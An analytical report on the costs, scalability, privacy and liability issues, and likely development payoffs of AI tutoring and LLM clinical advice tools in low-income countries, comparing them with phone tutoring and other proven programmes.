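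The trials of scans have also measured outcomes more closely tied to health. More people started TB treatment in Malawi, and more went to an eye clinic in Rwanda. TB drugs save lives, so earlier treatment is good evidence of a benefit, even though the trial was too small to detect a fall in deaths. Higher ratings for a chatbot's answers have no such established link to health. The Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues is unusual among LLM studies because it followed thousands of patients to see whether their treatment failed, but it tested advice to clinicians, not patients.

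## Cost, rival programmes and the move from pilot to public system

An LLM's answer costs a few cents at most, but a ministry that wants to use AI must also pay for devices, connections, training and support. With most of these costs included, the Nigerian tutoring programme produced much less learning per dollar than tutoring by ordinary phone call. The Nairobi health trial did not establish a benefit to patients, so the cost of achieving one is still unknown.

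### The cost of AI in a clinic

In the Nairobi trial the LLM cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues call this a positive signal, but they did not calculate the full cost of owning and running the system. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper would first need the computers, electronic records and staff coaching that Penda already had.

The budget of Horizon1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI's programme for African clinics, gives a rough idea of the difference. If a clinic saw 40 patients a day, 300 days a year, the budget of $50,000 per clinic would come to about $1.40 per visit over three years, or 35 times the LLM's price of 4 cents per visit. The true figure could be quite different, partly because the money also covers work in the surrounding communities.

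An extra $1.40 per visit is a lot in a poor health system. The Borgen Project's *AI Tools Outperform Clinicians in Rwanda Study* cites a World Bank estimate that governments and donors spend around $17 per person a year on health in low-income countries, while universal coverage would require about $60.

The trial did not measure the tool's effect on treatment failures precisely enough to show whether it is worth the money. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, preventing one failure would cost $8 counting only the LLM, or $280 at $1.40 per patient. The $280 figure looks high, because more than four in five failures in the trial involved neither death nor a hospital stay. If the tool prevents no failures, the remaining reasons to use it would be better notes and cheaper prescriptions.

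The antibiotic savings may not go to whoever pays for the AI. In a private clinic that sells medicines, lower spending on antibiotics benefits patients or insurers but reduces the clinic's sales. A ministry that supplies the medicines would keep the savings.

### What the Nigerian estimate counts

The World Bank puts the cost of its six-week Copilot programme at $48 per student:

| Item | Cost per student |
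|---|---|
| Writing the lessons and guides | $15 |
| Training tutors | $8 |
| Benefits for participants | $7 |
| Computers and other equipment | $6 |
| Data and instructional support | $4 |
| Tutors' stipends and transport | $3 |
| Travel, management and publicity | $5 |
| Copilot | $0 |

A second round could reuse the lessons, which would reduce the cost to about $33.

The World Bank team estimates that the programme produced 3.2 "equivalent years of schooling" per $100. The team equates the 0.24 SD gain in English with about 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling, in which students learn little, and divides that by the programme's cost.

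Comparisons between countries usually rely on another measure, the learning-adjusted year of schooling, which is the amount a student learns in a year in a very good school system. Angrist, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?*, set this at 0.8 SD. For Nigeria the calculation is:

- 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.3 learning-adjusted years per student
- 0.3 ÷ $48 × $100 = 0.6 learning-adjusted years per $100

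The World Bank team gives a range of 0.6 to 1.9. To get the higher figure, the team counted the gain three times, once for each remaining year of secondary school, which assumes the gain lasts that long. The lower figure is safer because the trial tested students only at the end of the six weeks.

A longer programme might not be much better value. The team estimates that a full year would cost $124 per student and add 1.25 learning-adjusted years if gains continued at the same rate, which is doubtful. Even then, the programme would add only about 1 learning-adjusted year per $100.

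The $48 also leaves out electricity and school buildings, and includes only the wear on computers during the programme. The nine schools already had computer labs. Suppose instead that each school had to build and equip one for $20,000, and that it lasted five years, at $4,000 a year. The trial had about 73 students per school, so the cost per student would depend on how many such groups used the lab each year:

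| Use of the lab | Lab cost per student | Total cost per student | Learning-adjusted years per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already built, as in the trial | Not counted | $48 | 0.6 |
| Six groups a year | $9 | $57 | 0.5 |
| One group a year | $55 | $103 | 0.3 |

The last two rows count some of the wear on computers twice, but this adds less than $6. A new lab could therefore be affordable if the school used it heavily, but would halve the programme's value if it went unused for most of the year.

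The World Bank team also estimates that the benefits were worth 161 to 260 times the cost, but this ratio is much less certain than the test results. It assumes that six weeks of tutoring raise wages by 14% throughout a 40-year career. The link between test scores and wages comes from Kenya because the team had no such data for Nigeria.

### Teaching by level, lesson plans and older software

Angrist, Evans and colleagues compared more than 200 education programmes and policies in 52 countries. Two kinds stood out for consistently good results at low cost, each producing around 3 learning-adjusted years per $100 on average:

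- **Teaching by level.** Teachers test children and group them by what they can do instead of by age or grade. A ten-year-old who cannot read practises letters and words, not the grade 5 textbook.
- **Structured lesson plans.** Teachers receive detailed plans, matching materials for students, and regular coaching. Kenya's Tusome reading programme is the best-known example.

Equipment such as laptops or textbooks had a median effect of zero when supplied without other changes. The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel's *2023 Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning* similarly rates teaching by level and structured lesson plans as "great buys" and hardware alone as a "bad buy". The panel drew heavily on an earlier version of the review, so its ratings are not independent confirmation.

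The panel rates adaptive practice software as promising, but only where schools already have the hardware. The cost can vary widely, as it has for Mindspark, the Indian program that Muralidharan and Singh later tested in public schools. J-PAL's *Disrupting Education?* puts its cost in the original trial, at after-school centres in Delhi, at about $15 per student a month. At that price, the gain of 0.37 SD in mathematics over four and a half months works out at about 0.7 learning-adjusted years per $100, close to the figure for Copilot in Nigeria.

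IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India’s Govt Schools* reports a projected cost of about $2 per child a month at large scale, excluding rent and utilities. But the gain shrank to 0.22 SD over 18 months in the larger trial. If the software had cost $2 a month there, it would have produced about 0.8 learning-adjusted years per $100, so the lower price would have done little more than offset the smaller effect.

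These figures are too rough to rank Copilot against Mindspark. Angrist and colleagues warn against relying on small differences, because researchers measure both costs and effects imprecisely. The gap between 0.6 and 3 is large enough to take more seriously, but it does not mean that every ministry should choose lesson plans over AI. Most of the best rival programmes teach young children to read and do arithmetic, and there are fewer cheap, proven options for teenagers who need help with essays or algebra.

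### Tutoring by ordinary phone call

Phone tutoring is perhaps the hardest programme for AI tutors to compete with, because it also gives each child individual help but needs no internet connection. Youth Impact, a charity that began in Botswana, developed it when Covid-19 closed schools. A tutor calls for 20 minutes a week, usually over eight weeks. The tutor gives the child a few arithmetic problems to find the first operation they cannot do, then teaches it. The family also receives weekly text messages with exercises.

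J-PAL's *Phone-Based Tutoring to Support Learning during School Closures* covers randomised trials of phone tutoring with 16,936 households in five countries. Tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.33 SD at a cost of $11 per child, while text messages alone raised them by 0.08 SD. In a typical week, 70–80% of families in the tutoring group took part, compared with the roughly 5% of students who use voluntary educational software as intended.

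The results appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where the lead researcher works, gives the paper's estimate as 3.6 learning-adjusted years per $100, while J-PAL gives 3.9. Both figures are plausible, since dividing 0.33 by 0.8 and then by $11 gives about 3.75 per $100. Both include the gain only once, as does the 0.6 for Nigeria, so phone tutoring is about six times as cost-effective as the Nigerian programme on this measure.

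That advantage was probably larger than it would be in normal times. The comparison children in some countries had hardly any teaching, and the gains were greatest there:

| Country | Start | Schools during the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | December 2020 | Reopened partway through | 0.09 SD |
| Nepal | January 2021 | Reopened partway through, with further closures | 0.14 SD |
| India | April 2021 | Partly closed | 0.21 SD |
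| Philippines | August 2021 | Closed | 0.45 SD |
| Uganda | October 2021 | Closed | 0.89 SD |

At $11 per child, the Kenyan gain would equal about 1 learning-adjusted year per $100. This is still more than the 0.6 for Copilot, but not by much. The test also covered only the four arithmetic operations the tutors taught, so a wider test would probably have shown a smaller gain.

Noam Angrist, who led the trials, attributes the rising gains partly to tutors and organisers getting better with experience. School closures could explain the pattern in the table equally well, because the last two trials took place where schools stayed shut. Angrist also works for Youth Impact and led the review that compares its approach with others.

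J-PAL describes a later follow-up of the Covid-19 trials that found benefits from calls during normal school terms, though it was not a randomised trial. J-PAL recommends using calls to supplement school rather than replace it.

An LLM could eventually hold the conversation in phone tutoring, which might lower the cost, since the tutor's time is a large part of it. But these trials tested only human tutors, and families may have kept answering because a teacher was calling.

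### Why pilots shrink in public systems

A pilot usually has more staff per student than a ministry could afford. At the Nigerian programme's ratio of one tutor or monitor for every 12 students, a programme for a million students at a time would need about 83,000 staff. With fewer staff, teachers would have less help when a student could not log in or began asking Copilot for answers.

The effect of hiring more teachers can depend on who manages them. In Kenya, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) found that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the programme, but not when the government did. The government paid many of these teachers late, and the teachers' union opposed the scheme.

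Phone tutoring is an encouraging exception. Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some families in Nepal and the Philippines to government teachers and others to charity staff. *Building Resilient Education Systems* reports gains of 0.31 SD with government teachers and 0.26 SD with charity staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A teacher who already has a phone needs little new equipment, which may make this programme easier for a government to run than a computer lab.

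Angrist, Evans and colleagues found that larger education programmes tended to have smaller effects. The link was no longer statistically significant when they compared programmes in the same country or of the same kind, so size alone may not explain the smaller effects.

AI programmes have further weak points:

- **Devices break.** If a fifth of a school's working tablets fail each year and nobody repairs them, 30 tablets become 15 in about three years.
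- **Donors leave.** A grant may pay for the first computers but not their replacements. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, which ended many projects before governments could take them over.
- **Companies change their products.** Copilot was free for the Nigerian schools, but Microsoft could start charging or limit its use. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Nairobi trial, from ChatGPT, although developers could still use it at the time.

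A new model may be better on average and still make mistakes the old one did not. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed measure of what the tool can do. A health ministry could keep a set of local cases with agreed answers and test each new model on them before clinics switch. This would cost far less than another trial, but someone would need to maintain the cases and have the authority to delay a switch.

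### Babylon's exit from Rwanda

Rwanda has already lost a national digital health service because the British company that ran it, Babylon, failed. Babylon launched the service, called Babyl, in 2016. Patients could use a basic phone to book a call with a nurse or doctor, and receive prescriptions and referrals by text message. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement with Babylon, and the national community insurance scheme paid for members' consultations. Babylon later added AI software to help its nurses question patients.

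More than two million people registered for Babylon's service in Rwanda, a country of about 13 million. But Babylon was losing large amounts of money elsewhere, mainly in the United States. It collapsed in 2023, and the Rwandan service closed seven years before the agreement was due to end.

Babyl was popular in Rwanda, a small market, but closed because of its owner's losses in a larger one, so its closure is not evidence that its advice was poor or that Rwandans did not want it. A government can reduce the risk from such losses by requiring the provider to give it the patient records in a usable form and to allow another company to take over the software. The same terms would be useful in agreements with today's AI companies, whose main markets are also elsewhere.

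### The large programmes

Horizon1000 began in January 2026, with Rwanda as its first country. In February, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation launched Evidence for AI in Health. According to the Borgen Project, the programme will spend $60 million over three years on studies of LLMs in clinics, software that reads scans, and models that predict which patients are at risk.

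The fund is larger than Horizon1000's whole budget, which is unusual because donors often spend far more on delivering a technology than on testing it. The fund's timing is less good, because its three years end in early 2029 and some results may arrive after 2028, when Horizon1000's clinics are due to have their tools.

The Gates Foundation pledged about $400 million for AI in education in September 2026. Gates argues that the path from pilot to wide use "could be much shorter than it was for earlier technologies" and expects broad use of the most promising tools within three years. Vota objects that the foundation is paying before it has results comparable to those from Brazil, where a state tested the essay-marking program Letrus before buying it. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, says that its education work is still fairly small. The foundation could also still release the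 pledged money in stages as trial results come in.

Some governments have already announced or begun national programmes. In December 2025 El Salvador, an upper-middle-income country, announced a plan with Elon Musk's company xAI to bring its Grok chatbot to more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. Malawi's national programme uses older technology, introducing tablets with adaptive reading and mathematics software in the early grades of public primary schools. The tablets work offline and charge from solar panels, and the software had already done well in several randomised trials in Malawi.

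Rival programmes are also spreading. The Indian state of Karnataka has committed to offering phone tutoring to more than a million students through its own teachers, according to J-PAL. The Center for Global Development's *Are Developing Countries Tackling the Learning Crisis with What Works?* finds that national education plans mention structured lesson plans and teaching by level more often than they used to, although a mention does not guarantee a budget.

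### Who answers for harm

If an AI tool recommends the wrong drug and a clinical officer prescribes it, the officer and the clinic are usually the first to be held responsible. Under most countries' laws, health workers are expected to use their own judgement, and AI companies' contracts often limit the companies' liability. This arrangement relies on health workers being able to recognise bad advice, but those in Kano often could not.

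When software records every alert, a court can also see which warnings an officer received. An officer who ignored a correct warning would have trouble defending that decision. Officers might therefore follow every alert, including the wrong ones, to protect themselves. A ministry could discourage this by telling staff they may overrule the software if they write down a reason.

Patients who use a chatbot alone have less protection, because no clinician can be held responsible and the company's terms often state that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Few patients in a poor country could afford to sue a company in California. A government that buys an advice service can use the contract to require the supplier to have a local office, carry insurance and report serious errors, but it has no such contract for the free chatbots that people find themselves.

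### Children's and patients' data

Many countries where these tools are being tested have passed data protection laws, including Kenya (2019), Rwanda (2021) and Nigeria (2023). All three laws give health information extra protection and restrict sending personal data abroad. The transfer restrictions matter because most large language models run on foreign servers.

The usual precaution is to remove names first, as Penda did in the Nairobi trial, but a note about a rare disease in a small village may still identify the patient. Running a model inside the country avoids sending the data abroad, but it requires more equipment and often means using a weaker model.

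Disputes over health data can also delay programmes. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a large health aid agreement with the United States after campaigners argued that it put patients' privacy at risk.

Human Rights Watch (2022) examined 163 educational products that governments recommended during the pandemic and found that 89% put children's rights at risk or violated them, often by tracking children and passing their data to advertising companies. A tutor chatbot can collect more sensitive information than most of these products, because children may tell it about their families or their health.

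In the Nigerian trial, students volunteered and their guardians signed consent forms. Parents are less free to refuse when a chatbot is part of compulsory lessons, because their child may be left with nothing to do. India's 2023 data protection law requires parental consent for anyone under 18 but allows exemptions for schools, so a school's contract with the supplier may protect students more than parental consent does.

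Free chatbots can also be less private than paid ones. Companies often train their models on conversations from free chatbots unless the user opts out, but they usually don't do this with the paid versions they sell to institutions. A ministry that chooses the free version to save money should check which terms apply to its students.

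## Whether broad access would change development outcomes

The largest claim for AI tutors and health assistants is that they would raise incomes and lengthen lives across poor countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that AI "can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The Bank mainly means spreading expertise, which normally takes generations of training. The Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) adds that this depends on governments acting quickly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

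Nobody has tested the whole claim, because the tools are only a few years old. It depends on two chains of cause and effect:

- **Schooling:** access → use → learning → learning that lasts → higher earnings → national growth
- **Health:** access → better advice → better treatment → fewer deaths

Trials of AI have tested some of the early links between access and development outcomes, but evidence on the later links comes almost entirely from research that did not involve AI.

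### How quickly test gains fade

Test gains usually shrink after a programme ends. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, pooled 87 randomised trials that tested students again at least six months later. They measured persistence as the later effect divided by the first, so a programme that raised scores by 0.30 SD when it ended and by 0.10 SD a year later would have a persistence of 33%. Most effects faded, and the main features of a programme explained little of why some lasted better than others. It is therefore hard to predict how long the gains from an AI tutor would last.

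Test score gains from short programmes can fade within a year. In North Carolina, students who failed an exam could retake it about two weeks later, after brief, intensive preparation. Gilraine and Penney (2025), in *Focused Interventions and Test Score Fade-Out*, found that these students scored much higher on the retest but had lost much of the gain a year later. The study found no benefit to long-term outcomes. The AI tutoring trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone did not include a similar follow-up test.

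*The Long-Term Impact of an Early Grade Reading Intervention on Learning*, a study of a South African programme, notes that there is less evidence from poorer countries. In Pakistan, Andrabi, Das and colleagues (2011) estimated that between a fifth and a half of what children learn persists from one grade to the next.

Test score gains can fade even when children remember what they learned. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, which uses data from 42 studies, supports the explanation that other children catch up. If a tutor teaches a child fractions early and the class covers them the next year, the child loses the lead but may still remember fractions. A tutor that continued from year to year might avoid this by moving the child on to new material. Some early childhood programmes seem to have improved adult lives even though their effects on test scores faded.

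### What skills add to earnings

People with better skills earn more, but most of the good data come from rich countries. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) found that workers in 23 mostly rich countries earned about 18% more for each additional standard deviation in numeracy. Family background or motivation probably explains some of that difference.

By that measure, a lasting gain of 0.3 SD would raise earnings by about 5%. The World Bank team in Nigeria assumed a 14% rise when it calculated the benefits of its Copilot programme, which implies a return of at least 45% per SD. This is a very high return to assume for six weeks of tutoring, although skills may be worth more where they are scarce.

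Better skills may also raise incomes less where there are few employers. The World Bank reports that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. A self-employed farmer who learns to read better may earn more by following advice on fertiliser, but has no employer who could raise their pay.

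A long trial in Ghana suggests how a shortage of good jobs can limit the gains from education. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2021), in *The Impact of Free Secondary Education*, followed 2,064 young people for 12 years after a lottery gave some of them secondary school scholarships. The winners stayed in school longer and knew more. But after 11 years only the women had gained in the labour market, mainly by getting scarce jobs, especially in government. If the number of such jobs is fixed, winners who get them displace other candidates, and educating everyone would raise national income by less than the winners' pay suggests.

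### Does schooling make countries richer?

Economists have argued about this for decades. Pritchett (2001), in *Where Has All the Education Gone?*, compared countries and found no link between how much schooling workers had gained and how fast output per worker had grown. He gave three possible reasons:

- Bad institutions may draw educated people into work that benefits them but not the economy, such as extracting bribes.
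- The supply of educated workers may have grown faster than the demand for them.
- Schools may have been so poor that extra years in them taught little.

Hanushek and Woessmann (2020), in *Education, knowledge capital, and economic growth*, develop the third reason. They compare countries by test scores rather than years of schooling, because students learn less in a year of school in Ghana or Peru than in Finland or Korea. They find that test scores are strongly linked to long-run growth. In their main estimate, a country whose students score one SD higher grows about 2 percentage points faster each year. One SD is a very large difference, roughly the gap in mathematics between Brazil and the average OECD country.

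Critics doubt that test scores cause the growth. NORRAG's *TINA comes to European Education?* calls the findings "deeply flawed". One objection is that many of the scores come from the same decades as the growth they are supposed to explain, and a country that gets richer can afford better schools. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) found a much weaker link when they compared scores with growth in later years. Hanushek and Woessmann maintain that the link holds in many different tests. But the exact size of the effect is very uncertain, because there are only a few dozen countries to compare and they differ in much besides their schools.

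Despite their different conclusions, both sides distinguish schooling from education. *Learning about Learning*, Pritchett's 2015 review of an earlier book by Hanushek and Woessmann, called the book "masterful" and praised it for making this distinction. That agreement helps the case for AI tutors, which aim to increase how much students learn, not how long they attend school. But Pritchett's first two reasons would still apply, so a country with corrupt institutions or few skilled jobs might gain little even if its students learned much more.

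### Better care and deaths

There is good evidence that more skilled primary care saves lives. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) reports an experiment run with the Nigerian government. Some randomly chosen communities received a doctor at the local health centre for about a year. Others received an extra mid-level worker, such as a nurse or midwife, and a third group received neither. The experiment supplied no extra drugs or equipment.

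Deaths in the first week of life fell by about 20% where a doctor arrived, but did not fall where a mid-level worker did. According to the American Economic Association, the reduction was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, from a starting level of about 3.6%. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the doctors' skill rather than from having extra staff. On tests of clinical skill, a doctor at the 20th percentile did about as well as a mid-level worker at the 80th.

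Okeke's work challenges sceptics who think that clinics seldom lack advice. He accepts that health workers often do less than they know how to do, but argues that many also know too little. He estimates that raising the average skill of a community's health workers by half a standard deviation would lower early infant mortality by 0.86 percentage points.

The size of the effect is somewhat puzzling, because the share of women who saw a doctor during pregnancy rose by only 22 percentage points. If only those women's babies benefited, their risk of death would have to fall by about 2 to 4 percentage points, which is most or all of their risk. The doctors may also have improved their colleagues' work, as the heads of the health centres reported, or the trial may have overestimated the effect.

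If knowledge spread from doctors to their colleagues, an AI tool might pass on some of it too. But the doctors also examined patients more often and could act on what they found. The trials of AI advice in Nairobi and Kano have not shown a comparable benefit, and there is little other evidence. The World Bank cites a search that found 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 tested tools for frontline health workers with real patients in places with few resources and measured the causal effects on health, quality of care or cost.

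### A worked estimate for one country

A rough calculation can show how much each link in the schooling chain matters. The values below are hopeful or cautious assumptions for one course of about 12 hours with an AI tutor.

| Assumption | Cautious | Hopeful | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students reached | 20% | 60% | Slightly below smartphone ownership in Africa; a large national programme |
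| Share of those who use it as intended | 5% | 70% | Voluntary software; supervised classes in Sierra Leone |
| Gain among users | 0.10 SD | 0.38 SD | The median education trial; students who finished the course in Sierra Leone |
| Share of the gain that lasts | 20% | 50% | The range in Pakistan |

Multiplying each column gives the lasting gain, averaged over all the country's students:

- Cautious: 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0002 SD
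- Hopeful: 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.08 SD

The optimistic estimate is 400 times the cautious one. The share of people who use the tutor makes the most difference: changing only that assumption in the cautious case multiplies the estimate by 14. Changing only the gain among users multiplies it by 3.8, changing only the share of people reached multiplies it by 3, and changing only the share of the gain that lasts multiplies it by 2.5.

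A free app can reach more students than supervised classes can, but it keeps a smaller share of them. With the hopeful values for learning and persistence, an app that reached 60% of students and kept 5% of them would produce a lasting gain of 0.006 SD. A supervised programme that reached 20% and kept 70% would produce 0.027 SD, almost five times as much.

If each SD raised earnings by 18%, the hopeful gain of 0.08 SD would raise them by about 1.4%, or about $17 a year in a country with an income of $1,175 per person. The cautious gain would be worth 4 cents a year. By Hanushek and Woessmann's estimate, a gain of 0.08 SD would eventually add 0.16 percentage points to annual growth, but only after about 40 years, once everyone in the workforce had taken the course as a student.

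A course every year could produce a much larger gain if each one built on the last. But the hopeful case assumes that the gain stops fading after one year. If half of the remaining gain also disappeared in the second year, the estimate would halve again.

The health chain is shorter, and a life saved does not fade. Suppose a country has a million births a year and 3.6% of the babies die in their first week, which is 36,000 deaths:

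- **Hopeful:** AI reaches clinics that serve half of the births and achieves half of the doctors' effect, a 10% reduction. That would prevent 1,800 deaths a year.
- **Cautious:** AI reaches a tenth of the births and achieves a twentieth of the doctors' effect, a 1% reduction. That would prevent 36.

These values are guesses, because no trial has measured the effect of AI advice on newborn deaths. The true effect could also be zero.

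### Estimates of AI's effect on growth

Most economic forecasts cover AI's effect on all kinds of work, mainly in rich countries, and they vary widely. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) gives a range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year.

The low figure comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that over ten years AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of the work in the US economy, weighted by its value, and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year. The high figure depends on the assumptions that AI keeps improving, most firms adopt it and workers benefit widely. AI has improved quickly since Acemoglu made his estimate, so his 4.6% looks low, though firms may still be slow to change how they operate.

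For poor countries, most forecasts predict smaller gains than for rich ones:

- **IMF.** Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, built a model of the world economy in which AI's effect depends on what each country produces, how well prepared it is and whether it can get the technology and data. Growth effects in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow this gap but probably not close it.
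- **Bank for International Settlements.** Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, used data on 16 industries in 56 economies. They expect generative AI to widen income gaps in the short run, because it helps knowledge-based industries most and rich countries have more of them.
- **OECD.** Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, give a similar reason and add weak digital infrastructure.

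These forecasts agree partly because they share the assumption that countries gain in proportion to how much office and other knowledge work they already do. But an AI tutor or health assistant might help most where such work is scarce. None of the forecasts tests this, and the World Bank says that nobody has measured the full effect of better education and health services on the wider economy. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence against the claim that AI tutoring and medical advice would speed development.

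### Would poor countries catch up?

The World Bank's most optimistic scenario would make poor countries grow faster but catch up more slowly. It estimates potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation, in the 2020s:

| | Without AI | Most optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 4.1% a year | 4.9% a year |
| Advanced economies | 1.2% a year | 3.6% a year |
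| Difference | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |

At the growth rates without AI, developing countries' output would double relative to that of advanced economies in about 25 years. In the optimistic AI scenario, this would take about 56 years. People in developing countries would still be better off with AI, because their own economies would grow faster.

Amodei is far more hopeful. In his 2024 essay he described a "dream scenario" in which AI improves economic decisions and speeds the spread of new technology, and developing economies grow by 20% a year. He presented this more as a goal than a prediction. That growth rate is about four times the one in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, and no large country has sustained anything close to it for long.

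The argument that AI could help poorer countries catch up faster rests mainly on how quickly it spreads. The World Bank notes that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. In low-income countries, however, only 0.7% of internet users had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with about 25% in high-income countries. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains between rich and poor countries to slower adoption, so wider access could narrow this gap considerably.

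But poor countries may struggle to pay for broad access. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports the World Bank's warning that they have heavy debts, weak investment and little capacity to build infrastructure and skills.

The Bank's advice is also more cautious than its slogan. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that the report favours predictive AI in government offices over generative AI in frontline services. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, AI weather forecasts helped farmers decide what to plant and how much to spend, and saved some of them up to $560. Tools like these might raise incomes sooner than tutoring, because farmers can benefit in the same season.

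### Lost service jobs

AI could also take away jobs that poor countries hoped would help them grow. Call centres and back-office work helped India and the Philippines create well-paid jobs without first becoming major manufacturers, and poorer countries have hoped to do the same. The industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines.

Generative AI puts few jobs in poor countries directly at risk. The World Bank estimates that it could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and raise productivity in another 16.2%. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2%. But the jobs at risk are disproportionately those that educated young people want. In India, generative AI reduced advertisements for the white-collar jobs most exposed to it, especially at entry level.

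The evidence on outsourcing is mixed. On one large freelance platform, jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the biggest losses in work that AI can easily do. A single platform is a poor guide to the whole industry, but AI's effect may appear first in freelance work because clients can stop buying it without breaking a long contract. Some studies find that AI increases outsourcing by making foreign workers more productive, and others find no effect. In one study, AI assistance made customer-support agents, many of them in the Philippines, about 15% more productive. That could help them keep their jobs, or let a company serve the same customers with fewer agents.

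Lost service jobs would also weaken the link between learning and earnings. The Nigerian programme taught English and some digital skills, which call centres and online clients pay for. If AI does more of that work, employers may pay less for these skills, even if AI tutors help students learn more. Skills such as farming, nursing or running a shop would probably hold their value better.

### What short trials can tell

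A trial that lasts a few weeks or months can measure whether people use a tool, what they learn and whether clinicians change their decisions. Poor results can rule out large development effects, at least for the tool tested. For example, a tutor that hardly anyone uses cannot raise national income. Good short-term results leave large effects possible but do not show that they would occur.

At little extra cost, researchers could test the same students a year later to see whether the gains had lasted, and check exam records a few years later to see whether more of the tutored students had finished school. This works only if the comparison group does not receive the tutor in the meantime, which will be hard to ensure as free chatbots spread.

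Effects on earnings take much longer to measure. The Ghanaian scholarship trial needed more than a decade, and by the time a similar trial of today's AI tutors finished, nobody would still be using that software. The trial could still show whether an early gain in learning leads to higher pay, but it would compare individuals, so it could not show what happens to wages when every student has a tutor.

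Newborn deaths are a more practical outcome to measure, because they happen soon after care and are common. If 3.6% of babies die in their first week, a trial would need about 11,000 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. To detect a 5% reduction, which may be more realistic for an advice tool, it would need about 170,000 in each group. Randomising whole clinics would raise both numbers. Only a national rollout, with the order of districts set by lottery, could include enough births to detect the smaller reduction.
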